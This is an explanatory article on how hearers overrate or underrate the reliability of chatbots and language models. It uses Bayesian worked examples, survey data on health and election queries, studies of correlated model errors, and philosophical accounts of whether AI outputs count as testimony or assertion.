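# Credibility Excess and Credibility Deficit in AI-Mediated Testimony

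## What it means to believe a source too much or too little

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is true, as a way for them to come to know it. People learn their own date of birth and nearly all of the news this way, so the term covers far more than statements in court. A hearer has to judge how far to believe the source, and can misjudge in either direction. A credibility excess is more belief than the source merits, and a credibility deficit is less. Philosophers developed both ideas for people listening to other people, but the ideas now also apply to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language, and to chatbots, the products that companies build on them.

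The wider label is AI-mediated testimony. It takes in claims that reach a hearer from an AI system, and also claims that come from a person by way of one, as when a model summarises, translates, drafts or scores what somebody said. (Philosophers dispute whether a model's own output is testimony in the strict sense.)

### A disagreement about two medicines

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes a daily blood pressure tablet, and tells her that the two are safe together. At home she asks a chatbot about the combination, and it answers that taking both can be dangerous and that she should talk to a pharmacist before starting the antibiotic. At least one of her sources is wrong, and she can't work out the pharmacology herself. Whichever answer she accepts, she will be deferring, that is, believing something because a source says it when her own reasons would not have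 settled the matter.

People are in her position fairly often. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 US adults, conducted in October 2025. In the survey, 76% said they come across conflicting health information at least sometimes, and 54% said that when they do, it is at least somewhat difficult to know which information to trust.

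A source's reliability, *r*, is the probability that its report on a given kind of question is correct. Suppose the doctor is right about drug interactions 95 times in 100 (*r* = 0.95) and the chatbot 85 times (*r* = 0.85). The patient doesn't know these figures, so she relies on estimates, usually unspoken. The credibility she gives a source, *c*, is the reliability she treats it as having. If she treats the chatbot as right 97 times in 100, *c* is greater than *r* by 0.12, which is a credibility excess. If she treats the doctor as right 80 times in 100, she gives him a credibility deficit of 0.15. Both mistakes make her less likely to take the antibiotic.

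The phrase "on a given kind of question" matters because a chatbot has no single level of reliability. It might nearly always be right about pairs of common drugs but do little better than chance on an obscure herbal supplement. A patient who learns to trust it on the easy questions, and then trusts it just as much about the supplement, gives it a credibility excess on that question, even if her estimate is accurate for medical questions on average.

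A person can believe a source too much even when the source is right. The chatbot may well be right about the antibiotic, in which case the patient who gives it 0.97 ends up with a true belief. She has still overrated the chatbot, and this will show up over many questions.

### Two standards for "too much"

So far, "too much" has meant more than the source's actual reliability supports. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who did most to popularize these terms, instead introduces excess and deficit in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) by comparing the credibility a speaker receives with what she would have received without the hearer's prejudice. Fricker's subject is testimonial injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower when prejudice lowers the credibility they receive. A speaker's accent, for example, can shift how much credibility she receives, especially in a one-off exchange, though it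 will rarely make a hearer reject something obvious or believe something incredible.

For Fricker, a hearer must match the credibility she gives a speaker "to the evidence that he is offering the truth". Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, calls this rule the Evidentialist Norm and argues that it is seriously inadequate on both epistemic and moral grounds. Other work uses the speaker's reliability as the standard. *Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* (2025), a Bayesian treatment, describes the long-running dispute as one about giving speakers credit "in excess of their reliability", and identifies two competing notions of credibility in it. Whether an excess counts as a wrong depends on which notion one accepts.

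The same person can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the patient now has better evidence. A published test found the chatbot right on 95% of interaction questions, and she has checked a few dozen of its answers against the leaflets in her medicine boxes, with results that fit that figure. Her evidence supports a credibility of about 0.95, and she gives it 0.95. But last week the company changed the underlying model, its accuracy on these questions fell to 0.85, and nobody announced the change. By Fricker's standard she has done everything right, but by the reliability standard she is giving the chatbot an excess of 0.10. It is hard to see what she could have done about it, so an excess need not be the hearer's fault, or anyone's if the company hadn't noticed the drop either.

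The reverse happens too. Her neighbour has never checked anything the chatbot says and believes it because it sounds like a doctor. If he treats it as right 85 times in 100, his trust matches its reliability exactly, but only by luck, and he still believes it more than his evidence warrants.

This difference affects how an excess can be corrected. The neighbour could improve by thinking harder about what he knows, but the patient can't, because her reasoning is already sound. She needs a defeater, which is evidence that removes or weakens the grounds for believing a source. In this case someone else has to supply it, for example through a notice from the company or a new round of testing.

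Without a qualifier, the words "excess" and "deficit" are best kept for the gap between *c* and *r*, because an experimenter who knows which of a model's answers are wrong can measure reliability directly. It is much harder to determine what a hearer's total evidence supports, and two careful people may disagree about it.

### Trust and reliance

The patient can rely on the chatbot without trusting it. To rely on a source is to act as if it is right, as she does when she leaves the antibiotic alone and rings the pharmacy. On many philosophical accounts, trust involves something more, because it can be betrayed. She would be annoyed if her kitchen scales were off, but if her doctor signed the prescription without looking at her other medicines, she would have a different sort of complaint, because he owed her some care. One can reasonably ask whether anyone can trust a chatbot in this sense,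 but she can rely on one either way.

Researchers who run experiments on people and AI distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. They define trust as roughly the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation, and reliance as something an observer can see, such as whether the user takes the advice. The two don't always match. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice, and someone else may have to rely on a system they don't much trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

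A small survey hints that trust ratings alone can miss differences in whether people act on a source's advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people recruited online where they got health information and what they did with it. Stated trust varied little between types of source, yet only 30 of the 63 chatbot users (48%) said they had followed the chatbot's advice, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The evidence is thin, because the chatbot group was small and the behaviour was self-reported.

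Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. These are different from credibility excess and deficit. Suppose the patient gives the chatbot exactly the credibility it deserves, 0.85, and has no other information to judge its answers by. Her best policy is to accept every answer, so over a hundred questions she will accept about 15 wrong ones. Each of those counts as overreliance, even though she gave the chatbot no more credibility than it deserved.

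She is calibrated, meaning that her confidence matches how often the claims are right, but she lacks discrimination, the ability to tell a source's correct answers from its incorrect ones case by case. Raees and Papangelis use a demanding definition of "appropriate reliance", which requires people to have this ability and act on it. When people follow bad advice in an experiment, that alone doesn't show that they think too highly of AI, because they may have had no way to recognize the advice as bad.

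### Where credibility can go wrong

When AI is involved, credibility can end up in the wrong place in four ways.

1. A hearer believes a model too much. This is the patient who gives 0.97 to a chatbot that merits 0.85.
2. A hearer believes a model too little. Had she closed the window because "it's only a machine", and had the warning been correct, she would have thrown away good advice.
3. A hearer disbelieves a person because of a model. Suppose the doctor was right and the patient dropped his view when the chatbot contradicted it. Her mistake is about the chatbot, but he is the one who loses credibility.
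4. A model takes the hearer's place and misjudges a person. Imagine that the clinic uses software to turn patients' own accounts into a short summary and an urgency score. If it scores her report of breathlessness low because of the way she phrases things, she has suffered a deficit before any human reads a word of it.

The fourth case stretches the vocabulary somewhat, because the software need not believe or doubt anything. For a credibility deficit, it is enough that the software's output understates how reliable her word is and that the clinic's staff act on that output. Fricker's point about accent applies fairly naturally to wording and spelling.

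### Why a fluent answer may still be wrong

Software splits the text given to a language model into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, *w*₁ to *w*ₜ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(*w*ₜ₊₁ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ). The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Developers can adjust how often it picks unlikely tokens, which makes the wording more or less varied.

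Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) stress in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that no step in this loop checks a sentence against facts about the world. The model draws true and false continuations from the same probability distribution, so it can write "the two are safe together" as fluently as "the two are dangerous together."

Their larger claims are more doubtful. They hold that models work on patterns in text and not on representations of the world, which other researchers dispute. They also argue that adding document search and other tools makes a system more convincing but not more knowing. That may be true if "knowing" requires a certain kind of inner machinery, but reliability is only how often the answers are right. If a chatbot gets more answers right by looking up an interaction database, it has become more reliable, however it works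 internally. The mechanism shows that fluent answers can be false, but finding out how often they are requires testing each model on each subject.

A person's fluency is some evidence of knowledge. A stranger who talks easily about how the liver breaks down antibiotics has probably studied the subject. A model writes easily about almost everything, so its fluency does little to help readers tell its good answers from its bad ones. Yet its manner still seems to affect how people judge what it tells them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people each prompted an AI health assistant that gave them incorrect information. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants who got a more conversational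 version of the assistant were more likely to find the information credible.

### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew in February 2026. They found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded a little differently. Daily users made up 24%, while 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. Pew got a higher figure for health when it asked in more detail. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, listed eight reasons in a June survey, and 34% of adults said they use chatbots for at least one of them. These reasons included learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22% of adults) and getting help deciding whether to go to a doctor at all (15%).

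Many people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes, as of August 2026.

Stated trust is lukewarm. Among people who have seen the search summaries, Eddy found that 58% have at least some trust in the information, up from 53% in Pew Research Center's findings a year earlier. Only 7% trust it a lot, and 41% trust it not too much or not at all. The pattern looks similar for news. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Of those who ever do, 57% say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes, so many people keep using a source they know gets things wrong.

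Using a source one doesn't consider highly accurate isn't necessarily foolish, since people want other things from a source besides accuracy. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 18% of those who get health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, while 48% called it highly convenient. The accuracy figure for health care providers was 65%. When Kikuchi and colleagues asked about helpfulness, 47% of chatbot health users said the information was extremely or very helpful.

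These surveys measure how much people trust AI but not how often it is right, so they can't show whether the public gives it too much credibility or too little. The 58% would be too trusting if search summaries were usually wrong, and the 41% would be too wary if they were almost always right. Trust also varies widely with use. In the Pew Research Center survey, 45% of people who often get health information from chatbots rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so only sometimes or rarely. Frequent users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or people who already thought well of chatbots may have been the ones who kept using them. A single survey isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

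## How misjudged credibility changes what a hearer concludes

The patient with the antibiotic overrated her chatbot by 0.12 and underrated her doctor by 0.15. Neither mistake sounds large. But suppose that before asking anyone, she thought it equally likely that the two medicines were safe together and that they were dangerous. If she had given both sources the credibility they deserved, the doctor's reassurance and the chatbot's warning together would have left her with a 23% chance of danger. With her own figures she arrives at 89%. (Both results assume that the two sources make their mistakes independently.)

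These numbers come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to follow with one source and one question.

### One source and a yes-or-no question

Let *p* be the probability a hearer gives a claim beforehand, which is called her prior. A source that she treats as reliable to degree *c* then says "yes". Her belief in the claim should become:

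*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and the source says it is true. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the claim is false and the source still says it is true.

Suppose the patient asks a weaker chatbot, one that is right 70% of the time, about a pair of medicines that she thinks has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Out of 100 such pairs, 30 are dangerous and 70 are safe. The chatbot correctly warns about 21 of the dangerous pairs and wrongly warns about 21 of the safe ones. Half of its 42 warnings are right, so after a warning she should think there is a 50% chance that the pair is dangerous. If she thinks the chatbot is right 95% of the time, she expects 28.5 true warnings and only 3.5 false ones, so she will put the chance of danger at 89%. If she thinks it is right only 50% of the time, she treats its warning as a coin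 toss and her estimate stays at 30%.

The size of the mistake also depends on what she believed beforehand. The table shows her belief after a "yes" from this chatbot, whose true reliability is 0.7.

| Prior | Too little credibility (*c* = 0.5) | Correct credibility (*c* = 0.7) | Too much credibility (*c* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
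| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Overrating a chatbot's reliability hardly changes what a hearer concludes if she was already fairly sure of the claim, but it changes her conclusion a great deal if the claim was unlikely. When a chatbot says "yes" to an unlikely claim, it is often wrong, and a hearer who trusts it too much doesn't allow for that.

Excess also distorts a hearer's conclusion more near the top of the scale. A "yes" multiplies the odds of the claim by *c*/(1 − *c*), which is 9 for a source at 0.90 and 99 for a source at 0.99. Rounding "very reliable" up to "practically always right" therefore makes this factor eleven times as large. In *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, Dyck (2025) simulates a research community using the same *c* and *r* and calls this effect amplification, where the hearer moves in the right direction but too far.

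### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers and that the source errs equally often in both directions. Real sources often don't meet the second assumption. A company might make its chatbot cautious, so that it catches 98% of dangerous pairs but also warns about 40% of safe ones. If 30 in 100 pairs are dangerous, this chatbot is right about 71% of the time, much like the chatbot above. Its warnings also have about the same effect, raising the patient's probability that a pair is dangerous from 0.30 to 0.51.

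When the cautious chatbot says a pair is safe, the chance of danger drops to about 1%, whereas the same answer from the even-handed chatbot leaves it at 16%. A patient who thinks of the cautious chatbot only as "right 70% of the time" will keep worrying needlessly. She needs to know how often the source says "yes" when the claim is true and how often it says "yes" when the claim is false. These two rates replace *c* and 1 − *c* in the formula.

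People also ask chatbots open questions, and then the number of possible wrong answers matters. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained why two centuries ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. In his example, someone draws a number from an urn of 1,000, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces number 79. The prior probability of drawing 79 was one in 1,000, yet the hearer should believe the witness to degree 0.9. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces a white ball, the prior is the same, but the hearer's belief should be only 9/1008, or under 1%. The results differ because a witness lying about the number has 999 false ones to choose from and would rarely pick 79, while a witness lying about a black ball can only say "white".

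McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a low prior does not lower a witness's credibility if it is low only because the claim is specific, as in a fair lottery. By the same reasoning, when a chatbot names an exact date, the hearer needn't be suspicious just because that date was improbable beforehand.

Laplace's 0.9 holds only if the false answers are evenly spread. If the witness has bet on number 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, belief in the announcement falls to about 0.08. A chatbot has no such motive, but its mistakes also cluster. If a rule changed last year and many web pages still give the old one, the chatbot's most likely wrong answer is the old rule.

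### Judging a source by what it says

So far the hearer has had a fixed opinion of the source. Often she has little or no opinion of it, and has to judge the claim and the source together. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model this in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer whose answers are unrelated to the truth, and the hearer doesn't know which.

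Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the source is perfectly reliable and a 60% chance that it is no better than a coin toss, which makes *c* 0.7. If the source asserts something she thought 30% likely, her belief in the claim rises to 0.50, as before, but her confidence that the source is reliable drops from 0.40 to 0.29. If she had thought the claim 70% likely, her confidence in the source would have risen to 0.48. Two people who start with equal trust in a source can therefore trust the source differently after hearing the same claim, if they disagreed about how likely the claim was.

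It is reasonable to trust a source less when it says implausible things, since sources that do so are more often bad ones. But this means that a hearer with mistaken beliefs will tend to lose trust in an accurate source and gain trust in one that shares her mistakes. In Erik Olsson's model, the other well-known one in this literature, the hearer considers every level of reliability from always right to always wrong, and her trust also rises when reports fit what she already believes. Allowing for a source that is always wrong doesn't help her much if she starts out mildly trusting and has no outside check, because each repetition of a falsehood makes it more believable to her, which then raises her trust in the source.

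The randomizer is also a poor picture of a language model because a model that has picked up a mistake from its training text can repeat it every time. Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions don't allow for this. Suppose a hearer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, asks a chatbot about it three times, and gets three "yes" answers. A coin would give that result only one time in eight, so on their assumptions her confidence that the source is reliable should rise from 0.40 to 0.73.

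In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether a model's agreement with itself indicates that its answer is correct. The study used 265,000 answers to questions from a graduate-level science test and a mathematics competition, drawn 50 at a time. A model can agree with itself because of a bias, a memorised shortcut or a preference for options in a certain position. Ding concludes that self-consistency can sometimes serve as a proxy for correctness but isn't a confidence score in its own right.

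### Reliability is not one number

A hearer who looks up a model's test results can still give it too much or too little credibility on a particular kind of question. For example, she might learn that the model is right about 90% of the time and have 90% confidence in each answer, even though its accuracy on that kind of question is much higher or lower.

Suppose a model is right on 98% of common questions and 60% of rare ones, and 80% of the questions people ask are common. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 0.90. A hearer who gives every answer a credibility of 0.90 is right on average, but she has an excess of 30 points on each rare question and a deficit of 8 points on each common one. Out of 1,000 answers, 96 are wrong, 80 of them on the 200 rare questions. If she could tell which questions were rare, she could catch those 80 mistakes by checking 200 answers, whereas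 she would have to check more than 800 at random to catch as many.

Real models can be uneven in how well they answer questions about elections. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 2,400 prompts about voting in ten US states to six models. Some prompts pushed false or misleading claims about topics such as past elections and drop boxes. In English, the models refuted 91% of these claims and endorsed about 1%. Other prompts were ordinary questions about how to vote. Of the English answers to these, 71% were accurate and complete, 12% were outdated or wrong, and the rest left out something a voter needed.

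It would be a mistake to trust a chatbot about a registration deadline because it carefully rebutted a conspiracy theory, though someone testing the chatbot might well do so. Journalists have debunked the famous false claims many times, so models have plenty of text to draw on, but few people write about a recent change to one state's rules.

The language of the question also mattered. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. The way a topic came up mattered too. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, nine answers mentioned the digits, but only four of those explained the signature check.

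These figures are probably worse than the national average, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and controversies. They also asked each question only once. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger test, which the firm Dewey Digital ran for Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. It found wide gaps between products. In an October sample from seven AI products, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or got a stated fact wrong. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A voter who gave every AI product the average credibility of 0.86 would have overrated Claude on these questions by about 19 percentage points and underrated ChatGPT by about 4.

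A reliability measurement is also specific to the setup tested. de la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards that companies build into their consumer apps, so a voter using an app might see different answers. Test results can also go out of date, sometimes because the models improve. States United's *AI and Elections*, from before the midterms, found that accuracy had improved, though answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI were incomplete and inconsistent.

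### Calibration and discrimination

The hearer who assigns 0.90 to everything is calibrated overall but does not discriminate between questions. Another hearer might separate the two kinds of question perfectly but assign 0.80 to the common ones and 0.30 to the rare ones. He discriminates well but is badly calibrated, because he underrates the model on both kinds.

He only has to raise his numbers, and a table of test results would show him by how much. She needs a cue in the question or the answer that shows which kind of question she has asked, so a table of overall averages won't help her.

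Some cues exist, but they tend to be rough. de la Fuente and colleagues found that only about a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, so a voter who noticed just the missing sources could tell better answers from worse ones a little. Counting citations wouldn't help much more, because the two best models in the test were the ones that cited the most and the fewest sources. Even a hearer who can spot every rare question doesn't know which 40% of the answers to those questions are wrong.

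### When a model passes on someone's word

Often the hearer never meets the original source. Suppose a witness is right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no matter, and a summariser reports what the witness said correctly 85% of the time. The summary is true if both are right, and also if both are wrong, because the second mistake then cancels the first:

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

A reader who takes the summary as the witness's own word gives it a credibility of 0.90, an excess of 12 points. The witness can also suffer a credibility deficit. If the reader later checks a batch of these summaries and finds 78% of them true, she may attribute the software's mistakes to the witness and conclude that the witness is right only 78% of the time.

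Reliability falls as the chain of testimony gets longer. For a yes-or-no matter, 2*r* − 1 measures how much better a source of reliability *r* is than a coin toss, and the value for a chain is the product of the values for its links. The witness has 0.8 and the summariser 0.7, so the pair has 0.56, which again corresponds to a reliability of 0.78. Adding two more summarisers of the same quality lowers the reliability to 0.64. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* gives the general rule that, as more witnesses hand down a story, the probability of the fact falls towards what it was before anyone testified. If there are many possible answers, a second mistake rarely corrects the first, and the reliability of the first summary is only about 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.77.

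All this assumes that the summariser's mistakes don't depend on the content, which may well be false. A summariser that tends to replace odd details with expected ones would be accurate on routine statements but poor on unusual ones, which often matter most in a patient's account of her symptoms.

### Three sources or one

Suppose a careful hearer consults three sources, each with a reliability of 0.7, and all three answer "yes" to a question on which her prior is even. If the sources err independently, her belief should be 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93. If all three repeat a single origin, she has heard from only one source, and her belief should be 0.70. Treating them as independent is double counting, and it produces a credibility excess even when she has judged each source's reliability correctly.

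Agreement between witnesses is especially persuasive when their answer is specific. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, two witnesses, one right 9 times in 10 and the other 7 times in 10, both announce that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the hearer should give their report a probability of 21/22. If it held 100, the probability rises to 2079/2080, because two liars would rarely pick the same false number. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. McGrew adds that agreement between independent witnesses can restore the credibility they lost by reporting something unlikely.

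This reasoning depends on the witnesses being independent. Laplace ruled out a "secret agreement" between them, and Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, likewise tie the boost from reports that fit together to independent sources. Language models can make the same mistake without any secret agreement. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked how long Arizona voters have to fix a ballot signature that officials can't verify, five of the six models gave the same wrong deadline in at least one language. They said five business days after Election Day, as under the old law, but the deadline for 2026 is five calendar days. A voter who checked several chatbots could easily have found that they all agreed, and by Laplace's reasoning would have been almost certain of a deadline that might leave their ballot uncounted.

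Researchers have measured how much independence is missing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine language models that labelled the same 1,000 or so items, as companies do when they use AI to grade other AI. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have managed less than one. A standard formula turns the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

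*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For *k* = 9 judges and ρ = 0.39, the formula gives 2.18 votes. Adding similar judges would barely help, because the result never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's agreement was still some evidence of correctness. All nine judges were right on 290 items, so their unanimous verdicts were right at least 85% of the time, but nine independent witnesses would justify much more confidence.

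The problem looks worse for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation among human forecasters. That range comes from earlier work, not from people answering the same questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

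Models from different companies can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct link between the two. The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. As models improve, then, each one's answer may deserve more belief on its own, while agreement from a second model adds less support.

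## Whether a language model's answer is testimony

The calculations above start from the hearer's existing opinion of her source. They don't show what that opinion should be when she has no record to go on. Many philosophers hold that she may believe what people tell her by default. To rely on a thermometer, she needs some reason to think it works. So she may have a default right to believe a chatbot's answer if it is testimony, but she first needs evidence of the chatbot's reliability if the answer is more like a thermometer reading.

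Suppose a pharmacist has cleared an antibiotic for a patient, who then asks her chatbot how to take it. It tells her to take two tablets three times a day. She takes the first two, then finds the leaflet, which gives the dose as one tablet, and tells the chatbot. It apologises and gives the correct dose. Philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, vouched for the first answer, whom she can hold to account for it, and what she was entitled to assume when she read it.

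### Three accounts of why people may believe what they are told

Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has other grounds, from her own observation, memory and inference, for thinking that the speaker is reliable. Philosophers usually trace this view to David Hume. For a reductionist, the patient needs the same kind of support for a chatbot's answer as for a doctor's answer or a thermometer's reading, and if she had none, she wasn't entitled to believe "two tablets". That support may be hard to get. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

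Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what someone tells her without first collecting evidence about the speaker, until she meets a defeater. Their best argument is that a child who had to check her teachers first would never learn anything. If this entitlement depends on dealing with a person, it doesn't extend to a chatbot's answer. If it covers any intelligible message that presents something as true, the patient was entitled to believe "two tablets" until she found the leaflet. Even then, many users already know that chatbots get things wrong, and that knowledge may itself be a defeater.

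On the assurance view, developed by the philosopher Richard Moran, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. That guarantee gives the hearer a reason to believe the speaker, and grounds for complaint if the statement is false. A chatbot's answer gives her this kind of reason only if somebody takes responsibility for its truth. If nobody does, the chatbot's apology for a wrong answer is only text, because there was no guarantor to owe her an apology.

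### Whether a chatbot can assert a dose

Most philosophers have reserved testimony for persons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to three assumptions: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something one can trust. The intention requirement looks the weakest. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's posthumously published diaries, though she didn't write them for those readers. Jennifer Lackey therefore counts a communication as testimony if the speaker intends to convey information or if a hearer reasonably takes it that way. A chatbot's answer such as "Two tablets" seems to qualify, but Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, which rules the chatbot out.

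In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. An entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, roughly the job of being true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next token fails the first requirement, because its outputs only have to be likely. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. If it does, the answer "two tablets" failed to perform that function, as a wrong thermometer reading does.

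The sanction requirement is harder for a chatbot to meet. According to *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024), hearers must keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. The patient can certainly judge the chatbot less credible, and developers may make it sensitive to such judgments when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. But a chatbot has nothing to lose, because there is little reason to think that it is conscious or cares about anything. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting bad readings. Pressing the button improves the thermometer without punishing it. The chatbot's apology may achieve even less, since it leaves the trained model unchanged, and the model could give the patient's neighbour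 the same wrong dose.

Williams and Bayne think chatbots do something like asserting, which they call "proto-assertion". They take the category from child development. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting, with only some of the abilities that full assertion requires. Chatbots can shift between stating, asking, warning and pretending, and they often defend a claim, explain it, or retract it when someone shows that it is wrong, as in the apology about the tablets. Williams and Bayne also grant that chatbots may lack full understanding, beliefs, intentions and a grasp of other minds.

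One case for treating a model's answers as assertions, at least in part, depends on whether the capacities needed for assertion come in degrees. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, and the reverse, which looks at least somewhat like belief. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compared four accounts of what a speaker may assert. It concluded that the tested models' answers probably reflect the rule that a speaker may assert only what she believes, rather than a rule that lets her assert anything true or anything her evidence supports. A model could know this rule without the rule applying to it, though. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that assertion comes in degrees, holding that a speaker either asserts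 or doesn't, as with betting or promising.

Even if proto-assertion is the right category, it doesn't determine how far the patient should believe the dose, because a chatbot could be less of an asserter than a ten-year-old and still be a far better source on antibiotics. Williams and Bayne note that adults trust children's statements more as the children prove more reliable, and a reductionist would recommend the same for chatbots.

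Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds that language models don't assert. When people pass on knowledge by telling, the speaker takes proper account of the hearer's purpose and acts on it, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. Within a joint project, a speaker who shows this respect is owed it in return, and anyone who withholds it is "mooching". But a patient who closes the window halfway through a chatbot's apology isn't mooching off anyone. Almotahari infers that models lack this attitude and so can't cooperate in the way assertion requires.

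One could object that a system might track a user's purpose very well and still have no moral claim on her. Almotahari answers that a state without that claim couldn't play the role of respect. This may be right about respect, but it doesn't follow that she needs a source's respect to learn a dose from it. Almotahari allows that models might transmit knowledge the way reliable clocks do.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers another way to explain the conversation without saying that the chatbot asserted anything. He suggests that the patient is playing along with a fictional speaker, much as a child pretends a cardboard box is a fire engine. A character in the fiction vouched for the dose and then apologised, but nobody actually did either, even though the tablets she swallowed were real. Williams and Bayne object that this view recognises no deep difference between a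 chatbot and a calculator.

### Who stood behind the answer

The company that runs the chatbot does have something to lose, since the patient can cancel her subscription, complain or perhaps sue. But nobody at the company considered her question, so it is hard to say that the company told her to take two tablets.

Philip Nickel suggested that machines speak as proxies. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and though she does the talking, he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne reply that no one is responsible for a typical chatbot answer in the way the father is. They contrast it with an example from Green and Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses each one. By the same reasoning, if the patient's clinic had supplied the chatbot and told patients to follow its dosing advice,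 the clinic would have vouched for "two tablets", though the words on her screen could have been the same without its endorsement.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a language model's answer isn't testimony because no responsible speaker makes the claim. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, Sparrow and Flenady treat assertion as an action that commits the speaker to defending a claim with reasons. A machine that can't be responsible for its actions therefore can't assert anything, and nobody has reason to believe its outputs until a person vouches for them. On their view, an apology from the machine doesn't make it responsible, because it makes no sense to attribute remorse to a machine. They also worry that people will blame someone for a claim he never endorsed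 and had no way to check.

Their conclusion seems stronger than their argument supports. Brandom discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot doesn't make a judgement, but Brandom concedes that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two are correlated. That correlation is all the listener needs to apply Bayes' rule. If the patient has checked a few dozen of the chatbot's dosage answers against leaflets, she can reason about the next one in the same way.

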